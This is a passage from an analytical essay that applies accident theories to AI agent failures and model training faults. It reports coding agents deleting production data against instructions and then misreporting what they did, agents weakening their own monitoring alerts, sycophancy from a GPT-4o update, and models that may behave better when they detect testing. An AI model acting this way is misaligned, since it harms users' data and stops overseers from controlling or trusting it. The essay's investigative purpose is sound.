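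Waymo's failure was a latent-condition accident, because a load test could have exposed the weakness without anyone predicting a fire. Waymo had records of requests from earlier outages and could have worked out how many a larger outage would produce across its current fleet. The coupling was tighter than it first appears, because pausing the service did not clear the cars already on the road, but Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic lights going dark and the backlog.

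### Is technical debt a latent condition?

These verdicts mostly depend on one missing check each, such as a staged rollout or a load test. Technical debt, however, accumulates from many choices, most of which may have been sensible at the time. If that accumulated debt is itself a latent condition, Reason and Perrow may be describing different stages of one process, with Reason's theory covering the years in which connections build up and Perrow's covering the minutes in which some of them interact.

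Debt fits the definition well because it comes from earlier decisions and may do no harm until something triggers it. Sculley and colleagues warn that hidden debt "compounds silently". They suggest that engineers look for it in advance by removing one input at a time to see which ones the model barely needs, or by labeling every data source so that software can trace who uses it. Such checks resemble the general indicators of health that Reason hoped for. But Sculley and colleagues admit that they have no strict measure of debt, so nobody can yet say how much is dangerous.

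The main objection is that the danger may lie in interactions between parts rather than in any of the choices. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could affect each other, which is 45 pairs for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100. Adding one more part to the larger system creates 100 new pairs. A reviewer can correctly approve every part without considering most of the pairs, so accumulated choices can produce interactive complexity that nobody chose. *Normal incidents*, a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, similarly argues that an incident can happen even though everyone involved used reasonable judgement at the time. For such an incident, the answer to question 2 would be no for every decision an investigator could name.

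However, most of those pairs never interact, and engineers can limit which ones do. Letting a system grow for years without recording its connections is also a decision, though a vague one. An investigator can at least check whether anyone kept a record or asked for one. Technical debt therefore qualifies as a latent condition. But finding it isn't enough to classify an accident, because nearly every large system has some, just as nearly every accident has an earlier decision behind it.

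The idea of a single process is largely right. Reason expected complex, tightly coupled systems to hold more latent failures. The idea also brings his remedies closer to Perrow's, since deleting unused inputs or freezing copies of data reduces technical debt and also makes a system simpler or more loosely coupled, as Perrow wanted.

The question remains whether somebody could have recognised the danger in time. At Cloudflare, an engineer could have asked why settings did not go through the same release stages as software. It is much harder to identify a question that would have protected Anthropic from the compiler bug. Its engineers triggered the bug while reducing technical debt, when they deleted a workaround that seemed no longer necessary.

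## Accidents with coding agents

Anthropic's engineers deleted their workaround by hand, but at many software companies a coding agent now makes such changes. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a database. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, passes it the task, runs the commands it generates and feeds back the results. This cycle may repeat for hours without anyone approving each step.

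Four defences usually limit the harm a coding agent can do, and programmers relied on all of them long before AI. A separate test system lets programmers try out changes without affecting production, the live system that customers use. Permissions limit what an account can read, change or delete. Confirmation steps require a person to approve risky actions. Backups let people undo damage.

Suppose the bank asks an agent to tidy up the code of its fraud model, and the agent generates a command that deletes the payment records. On a test system, the command destroys only copies. If the agent's account can only read production data, the command fails. If the command needs confirmation, an engineer can refuse it. If the bank has a backup from the night before, it loses a day's records at most. Telling the agent not to delete anything is a much weaker defence, because it works only when the model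 follows the instruction, whereas the permission limit works whatever the model generates.

### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his posts. On 18 July he complained that the agent kept producing fake data and false reports that hid bugs. Then he found that his live database was empty. According to SaaStr, it had held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

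Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes messages in which the agent said that a file of standing instructions contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But in The Register's report, Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings follows a complaint about a database full of fictional people, so the warnings may have been about fake data rather than the freeze.

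The agent's own later messages are the only public evidence of which command it ran. In one, it wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because the database appeared empty, and that this seemed safe because Drizzle, a database tool, had reported "No changes detected". A push changes a database to match the structure defined in the code. Prisma, which makes a similar tool, says that such commands are for development and will delete any data that no longer fits the new structure.

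This explanation is inconsistent. The push could not have emptied a database that was already empty, and it should have had nothing to delete if Drizzle had found no changes to make. Perhaps the data was still there and the agent's queries came back empty for some other reason, or an earlier command had removed the data. A language model asked to explain an accident will produce a plausible story whether or not it matches the logs.

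Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the outline of the incident in a 20 July post that NDTV reproduces. He wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which "should never be possible". He promised a refund and a post-mortem. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) describes Replit's blog posts later that month as being about new features.

The agent's messages also stated that nobody could recover the data because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and by 19 July a rollback had restored the data. Accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did so himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes, but according to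 SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on the subject.

The false message could have done more harm than the deletion, because Lemkin might have given up. He was relying on the agent to find out what had happened, much as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on a lamp that showed a stuck-open valve as closed. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a message.

By 21 July, Replit was giving new apps separate databases for development and production. It also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to its documentation and began work on a mode for planning without changing code. None of these changes enforces a freeze while the agent is working, and Lemkin reported on 20 July that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. Separating the databases matters more, because it limits the damage when the model ignores an instruction. According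 to Replit's 2026 documentation, the agent reads production data only through a read-only copy. Replit's *Data recovery* adds that customers can restore a production database to an earlier point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

The deletion was a latent-condition accident. Keeping test and production data apart is standard practice, so Replit could have recognised the danger of a shared database without predicting what its agent would do. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the company originally used one database because it made changes simpler, though it could cause problems at deployment. Lemkin was less able to recognise the danger because he had assumed that the databases were separate. The command also took effect too fast for him to stop it, but the rollback later provided the missing slack.

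### Kiro and the meaning of "user error"

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

In a public reply, Amazon called the report inaccurate and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

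Both accounts involve excessive permissions, so they conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the agent received the same permissions as the engineer, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. They also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although it had told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

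The misconfigured role behind the December interruption was a latent condition in Reason's terms, because it could do no harm until somebody or something used it, although the label "user error" suggests an active failure. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, also addresses a latent condition. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. This is true of the permissions, but it leaves out the choice to delete a live environment, which an engineer typing the command might have hesitated to make. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures that would let outsiders compare.

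One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee said this after the outages, but a second person's approval was already normal practice before them, so the Kiro interruption was also a latent-condition accident.

Some later incidents at Amazon are harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error do more damage than it should have. That again sounds like a missing defence, but too few details are public to classify the incidents. The same is true of a case from a blog post by Vanlightly, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

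### The records an investigator needs

Aviation investigators have a standard scheme for sorting the human causes of accidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose something similar for agents, with three groups of causes:

- **System factors** stay the same whoever uses the agent. They include its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its scaffolding and its system prompt.
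- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in the agent's own processing, at the stage of observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only for flaws visible in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. These errors come last in the chain of causes and arise from the other two groups.

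Investigators need three kinds of record to check these possibilities. Activity logs contain every prompt, command and result, with timestamps, and the model's reasoning trace, which is the working text it generates before acting. System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and any recent changes to it or its scaffolding. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after. For a serious incident, investigators may also need access to the system to rerun the events. Some records are kept only briefly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

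The framework sorts the evidence on Replit as follows.

| Factor | What seems to have happened | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The agent could run several commands without separate approval | Scaffolding logs and change log |
| Contextual: tools | The agent had direct access to live data | Permissions, and the state of the database before and after |
| Contextual: task | Lemkin had no way to ask questions during a freeze without exposing his code to changes | His prompts |
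| Contextual: information | The agent lacked the documentation on rollback | Everything the model received |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent took an apparently empty database as a reason to act | Reasoning trace |
| Cognitive: decision-making | The agent ran a push without asking Lemkin | Reasoning trace and command log |

The evidence for the two cognitive rows is the weakest because it comes from messages that the agent generated after the event. The verdict depends mainly on the row for direct access to live data, which has much better evidence because Lemkin and Masad both described that access. Ezell and colleagues had a similar problem with a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could use public documents to list possible causes in each group, but not to tell whether the model had failed to recognise malicious instructions or had recognised them and complied.

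Investigators using the framework will tend to find latent conditions, as they would in any accident analysis, and it has no separate category for interactions. One of its examples is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the combination of several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused this. An investigator could list each change under system factors and still miss the interaction between them, which Perrow would consider the main point.

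### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The registry includes both actual accidents and weaknesses that researchers demonstrated, so it records how each event came to light separately from whether it harmed anyone.

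| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share depends on the mix of sources and is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

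Each record describes the mechanism by listing the kind of system, how autonomous it was, what triggered the event and whether the agent itself acted. The registry codes Replit's agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without separate approval, but within a task the user had delegated. Records also carry one or more codes from a list of ten agent risks by OWASP, a software security organisation. "Tool misuse" covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and "rogue agents" covers harmful behaviour outside an agent's authorised scope. The deletion seems to fit both, since the agent's account could change the database and Lemkin had forbidden the agent to do so.

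The 92 failures without an attacker are the most relevant to Reason's and Perrow's theories. In 38 of them, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and 34 of those did real harm. Another 44 involve physical machines that don't use generative AI. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker, so the tests don't cover failures like Replit's.

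The registry contains no good evidence that autonomy itself makes agents more likely to cause real harm. Among generative agents that acted, real harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8% for assistants, but most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone. Among failures without an attacker, real harm occurred in 13 of 16 for fully autonomous agents and 16 of 17 for semi-autonomous ones.

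The registry also cannot settle how each case should be classified, because it lacks facts that Question 2 depends on. The agent's tools and privileges are unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources do not mention how the safeguards performed. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second reviewer checked them but did not work independently. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents. The registry is useful for finding cases, which an investigator then has to examine one by one.

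### Operator or component?

The registry marks 113 of its records as debatable on who or what acted. Even where an agent clearly acted, it is not obvious what kind of failure that was. Reason's active failures are the acts of people operating a system, and Lemkin's agent was operating one when the data disappeared, so the deletion could count as an active failure. But a company also builds and installs an agent, like the relief valve at Three Mile Island, so the deletion could also count as a component failure.

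If the agent was an operator, its command was only the trigger. Question 2 then applies to the conditions the agent inherited, such as the shared database, and the accident is a latent-condition accident. If the agent was a component, Question 2 also applies to the decision to rely on it. That part of the classification is undetermined, because it is not public whether Replit knew how often its agent ran destructive commands against instructions. The accident as a whole is still a latent-condition accident because of the shared database.

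Amazon treated Kiro as a tool and the engineer as its operator. On that view, the active failure was letting the agent proceed without a second person's approval. If Kiro was the operator, the active failure was the deletion, and the engineer was more like a supervisor. The excessive permissions are a latent condition either way, so the choice affects who gets the blame more than how the accident is classified.

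Whether the agent's error is treated as an operator's slip or a component failure matters more when the defences are sound. Suppose the bank has a test system, tight permissions, confirmation steps and backups, but its agent still does harm through a change it was allowed to make, such as setting the threshold for blocking cards too low. If the error is treated as an operator's slip, neither explanation fits, because nobody overlooked a danger and the change didn't combine with anything else. If it is treated as a component failure, the classification depends on how the bank had tested the agent. If the bank had skipped an obvious test, this is a latent-condition accident. If it had tested thoroughly and the agent had always behaved well, the harm looks like an epistemic accident. It would be a system accident only if the agent's change had combined with something else in a way nobody could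 have foreseen.

A company can test a coding agent far more than a human control-room operator, because it can run the same agent thousands of times on a copy of its data. If the bank's agent runs a destructive command in one session out of 2,000, and the bank holds 50 sessions a day, it can expect one such command about every 40 days. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault beforehand, the bank would need about 6,000 trial sessions, since (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 is about 0.05. The trials would help only if they resembled real use.

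Reason's distinction between types and tokens resolves most of the problem. A model's tendency to run destructive commands exists before any particular session, so it is a latent condition that developers can look for. A single deletion is a token of that tendency and an active failure. Evidence of the tendency existed before the Replit incident. Ezell and colleagues cite 2024 research on agents that do not follow instructions, and a case from the same year in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the computer unusable.

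It is harder to say whether breaking the freeze was an error or a violation. Reason defines violations as deliberate, so classifying the agent's action as one would require knowing how the model arrived at it. The distinction matters for prevention because a clearer instruction might have worked if the model misinterpreted the freeze, but even eleven warnings would not have been enough if its training had favoured finishing tasks over obeying limits.

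A defender of Perrow could reply that an agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so its designers cannot anticipate every sequence. With only 20 commands, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five. A permission limit applies to all of them, so neither Replit nor Amazon needed to predict the harmful sequence in order to block it. But limits protect only against harms that somebody thought to rule out, and an agent with no permission to change anything would be of little use. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, some of which still had no satisfying explanation.

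## When a trained model hides the cause

Later in October 2026, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents doing coding tasks had weakened or disabled alerts on the system that monitors them. It had no satisfying explanation for these either, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*. OpenAI can study its own models in ways that no outsider can. If even the developer can't explain why a model misbehaved, an investigator may be unable to classify the failure at all. The worry amounts to an argument:

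1. To classify a failure, an investigator must know what would have happened if somebody had made an earlier choice differently.
2. If that choice concerned the training of a model, the investigator often cannot read the answer from the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. Training the model again without that choice is expensive, and the results vary from one attempt to the next.
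4. The available evidence may therefore fit both Reason's explanation and Perrow's.

Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination. It is real, but it affects fewer failures than the argument suggests.

Premise 1 is true, because answering questions 1 and 3 requires working out what would have happened if a choice had been different. But an investigator can often do this for a choice made outside the model. Nobody has publicly established why Replit's agent ran its destructive command, yet a separate production database would have protected Lemkin's data whatever the agent did. Volvo could simulate the Tempe crash with its own automatic braking switched on without knowing why Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg. The argument can undermine a verdict only when the verdict depends on a choice made in training, such as the data, the rewards or the mix of changes in an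 update.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The people who made those choices may not have determined how the model would behave. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may behave differently in use.

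Suppose the bank trains its fraud model ten times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights. All ten versions catch 90% of the fraud in the test data. But on payments abroad, which the test data hardly covers, some versions wrongly block 1% of honest customers and others block 8%. The bank can't use the test results to choose between the versions, so it may launch one of the worst.

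D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times, changing only the random starting point. On the standard test, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one. A larger classifier trained on many more images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated test, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so scale reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They found the same pattern in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease, whose performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

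The validation gap in the Epic sepsis model was a different problem. When training data does not suit the job, every model trained on it tends to share the fault, and somebody who compares the data with the job can predict it. In an underspecified process, only some models have the fault, and the difference comes from random numbers that nobody thinks of as a decision. Investigators can still examine the earlier decision to launch without a further test. Whether anyone could have recognised the danger of that decision depends on whether they had a reason to run the test. A bank has a reason to check foreign payments, but it may have none to check a situation that nobody has imagined.

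### What researchers can learn from a finished model

Premise 2 is weaker than it was in 2020. Much of the recent research concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity that they call "misaligned persona" features. These features predict the bad behaviour, and changing their activity changes the behaviour. This is good evidence of how a model produces its bad answers, and researchers can obtain it without retraining the model.

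A model's internal representation is weaker evidence about which human decision was responsible for the failure. Other work that Reddy and colleagues cite found that different kinds of bad training data lead to much the same representation, so an investigator who finds it in a model learns little about which dataset put it there.

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Reddy and colleagues calculated the direction in which each example would push the weights, and compared it with the direction for harmful answers from the finished model. A random example of insecure code scored higher than a random example of secure code 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The method can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight chips, but a result of 60.4% would be weak evidence of what caused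 a failure.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested influence scores by retraining. A model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples cut this to about 40%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. The scores therefore identified examples that contributed more than average, but most of the misalignment remained without them. The most influential examples also differed between models, although every model in the study became misaligned when trained on the same data.

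Classification usually depends on the effect of the whole dataset, because people decide whether to include a dataset but seldom decide on a single training example. An investigator could confidently conclude that the bad career advice caused the misalignment without knowing which pieces of advice contributed most.

A company's own training records can be more useful still. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Engineers then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with the model's other answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores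 to the answers that mentioned them.

OpenAI reported no retraining experiment, but this is still strong evidence that one reward signal caused the pattern. The investigation was slow. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, and its next model was already in training before anyone found the cause. Goblins are also unusually easy to trace because a computer can count a rare word, while flattery or bad judgement is much harder to count.

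### Cost and chance

Premise 3 is right about the amount of computation required. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 training examples one at a time, using 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with a different example missing from each, which took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. The model was GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than a current chatbot.

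Randomness also limits what any analysis of the data can show. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the error of a prediction about retraining into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between training runs

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from chance and has been described as "unattributable" to data. According to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the dataset determines a range of possible models. The company released only one of them. Influence scores also vary between runs, so according to *f-INE* (2025), deleting the examples that scored as influential in one run may not change the next model predictably.

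Ilyas and Engstrom get around this by fixing the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They can then predict how one particular model would have turned out with different data, which is closer to what an accident investigator needs to know. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to train Gemma-2B, a small language model, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results. However, removing 1% of the data is a small change compared with removing a reward signal. An investigator would also need a record of the original random choices. Attribution is harder still when a model's behaviour affects the data it learns from next, because changing one example can change all the later data, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains.

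Random variation makes Perrow's explanation harder to establish than Reason's. Suppose a company measures how often its chatbot flatters users, and the figure varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To measure the effect of one change, it trains 12 models with the change and 12 without. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/12), or about 2 points. To show that two changes interact, it must train four versions (with neither change, each change alone, and both) and check whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. With 12 models of each version, the standard error is 5 × √(4/12), or about 2.9 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 24 models of each version, or 96 training runs instead of 24.

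### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The company's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

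OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A reward signal scores the answers a model produces in training, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

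The update did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update.

The lack of a sycophancy test supports classifying this failure as a latent-condition accident. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users noticed the problem within two days, so even a crude test would probably have found it.

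The testers' unease is weaker evidence, because "slightly off" does not identify the danger. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the channel existed before the release, as their article implies, OpenAI had a specific warning.

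Each change had looked beneficial alone, so their combined effect supports classifying the failure as a system accident. Suppose a user proposes a bad business idea, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals each give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the three signals.

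| Weight of the new signals | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% for either one alone | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 20% for each, 40% in all | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Engineers who tried either signal alone would see the honest answer score higher, but with both, training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and some of its changes may not have worked through rewards, but a combination of individually harmless changes could plausibly have caused the failure.

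The evidence that the combination of changes caused the sycophancy is weak. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. They also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the restored March version was too flattering as well. Some of the sycophancy therefore came before this combination.

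Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage. But after an outage, engineers can often confirm the cause by reversing one change, as Cloudflare's did when they replaced a faulty file and traffic recovered. OpenAI's rollback reversed every change at once, so it could not show which of them mattered. Several retraining comparisons would help:

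| Version to train and test for sycophancy | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| March version plus the ratings reward | Whether that reward was enough on its own |
| April update without the ratings reward | Whether the other changes were enough without it |
| March version plus each other change, one at a time | Whether any of them did harm alone |
| April update with the main reward at its earlier strength | Whether weakening that reward was the cause |
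| April update again, with new random numbers | How much of the result was chance |

If adding only the ratings reward to the March version made it as sycophantic as the April update, the verdict would be a latent-condition accident. If the changes did little individually but a lot in combination, the verdict could be "both". It could not be a system accident alone, because OpenAI could have recognised the danger of releasing the model without a sycophancy test, whatever caused the flattery.

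Retraining cannot show whether anyone should have foreseen the combination. An investigator would need to see what OpenAI's engineers knew about each signal when they set the weights. Without that evidence, the failure could be a latent-condition accident alone or both a latent-condition accident and a system accident. The first seems more likely, because it is not surprising that people give high ratings to answers that flatter them. A sycophancy test is the right remedy in either case, but if the changes did interact, OpenAI should also release fewer of them at a time.

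OpenAI may be able to find out without retraining anything. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its engineers had created many candidate versions with slightly different recipes. If the company kept them, it could test each one for sycophancy and fill in part of the table. Until somebody does this, public accounts of such failures will tend to favour Reason's latent-condition explanation, because a missing test is easier to see than an interaction during training.

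### Causes that nobody could have recognised

OpenAI had a name for the fault it failed to test for, but even a much more careful company might miss some causes. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data, so a company that checks each dataset separately may miss the danger.

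Such harm is difficult, but not impossible, to predict from the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. Leading models that only read a sample of the data did little better than chance. The best method, which combined an AI auditor's reading of the dataset with statistics from earlier training runs, was right 69.7% of the time when half the cases were harmful. Only about 22% of cases in the original test set were harmful, so if the method is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, about 39% of its warnings there would be correct. Warnings that accurate would justify a closer look at the data, but it would be harsh to blame a company for not having them.

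In such a case the upstream cause exists, but nobody could have recognised it at the time. The answer to question 2 is no, as it probably was for Anthropic's compiler bug, so this is not a latent-condition accident. If the harm came from two datasets that were each safe alone, and nobody could have foreseen the effect of mixing them, it was a system accident. If it came from one dataset that the developer had good reason to trust, it was probably an epistemic accident.

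Few failures are likely to qualify, because a company can test the finished model as well as the data. The training data in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) looked harmless to content filters, but the misalignment it caused was broad enough for standard tests to catch after training. A company can argue in its defense that its data looked safe only if its model also passed reasonable tests. Published findings also weaken that defense, as earlier chatbot failures did for Grok. Since November 2026, developers have had less reason to assume that adding clean data can only help.

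### Opacity and secrecy

A failure's classification may be undetermined because nobody knows the cause, which better science might fix. If somebody knows the cause but has not published it, disclosure would fix the problem, provided that the company kept the records.

Records can establish much about an incident even when the model's behavior remains unexplained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anyone with the logs can verify this upstream cause without knowing why the models acted as they did. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after assembling transcripts to share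 with METR, an independent evaluator, and noticing some that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Outsiders seldom have such access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only such a report can judge the company's reasoning but cannot check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

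Evaluators with more access to a model may still disagree about why it behaves as it does. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested.

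| Open question | What is missing | Would disclosure answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did Uber's training data include people pushing bicycles? | A description of the data | Yes |
| What caused the corrupted output from Claude in August 2025? | Details of the faulty setting | Probably |
| Did GPT-4o's sycophancy need several changes at once? | Reward weights, and test results for other candidate versions | Largely |
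| Why did newer Claude models behave better in testing? | A way to separate better training from awareness of the test | Not by itself |
| Why did OpenAI's agents weaken their own monitoring? | An explanation that OpenAI itself lacks | No |

Anyone who classifies a failure as undetermined should state which kind of information is missing, because a company can easily use its model's opacity as an excuse. Even if nobody can explain the model's weights, the company may still hold test results, change logs and staff messages that would show whether somebody recognised the danger.

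## The systems-theory objection to both categories

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to both Reason's and Perrow's explanations because in both, accidents result from something that went wrong, such as a poor decision or a set of failed parts. In her own model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a matter of control, and an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not any part has failed. If she is right, an investigator with full access to a company's records could still be sorting failures into the wrong categories.

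### How STAMP works

The model starts from safety constraints, the conditions that must hold for a system to be safe. For example, air traffic control must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a whole organisation, enforces a constraint by sending control actions to the process below it. It uses feedback about the process to update its process model, which is its current picture of the process. If that picture is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still do something dangerous.

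Controllers form a hierarchy. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes company managers who send down a safety policy, standards and resources, and get back status reports, risk assessments and incident reports. Development and operation have separate hierarchies, which must exchange information. For example, an aircraft maker must tell airlines what standard of maintenance it assumed in its safety analysis, and needs to hear from them how the aircraft perform in service.

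The main systems-theory example of an accident without a failed component is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the craft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software's designers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs, engines and software all met their specifications, but the software's process model, its internal representation of the lander's state, showed the craft on the ground while it was still in the air.

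Perrow's definition of a system accident requires several failures, so it excludes this case. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) nevertheless uses his term for accidents of this kind, giving it a wider meaning than he did.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the model before an accident. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure. For each control action, such as the bank's fraud model blocking a card, they ask how it could be unsafe if the controller omitted it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or kept it going for the wrong length of time.

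| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
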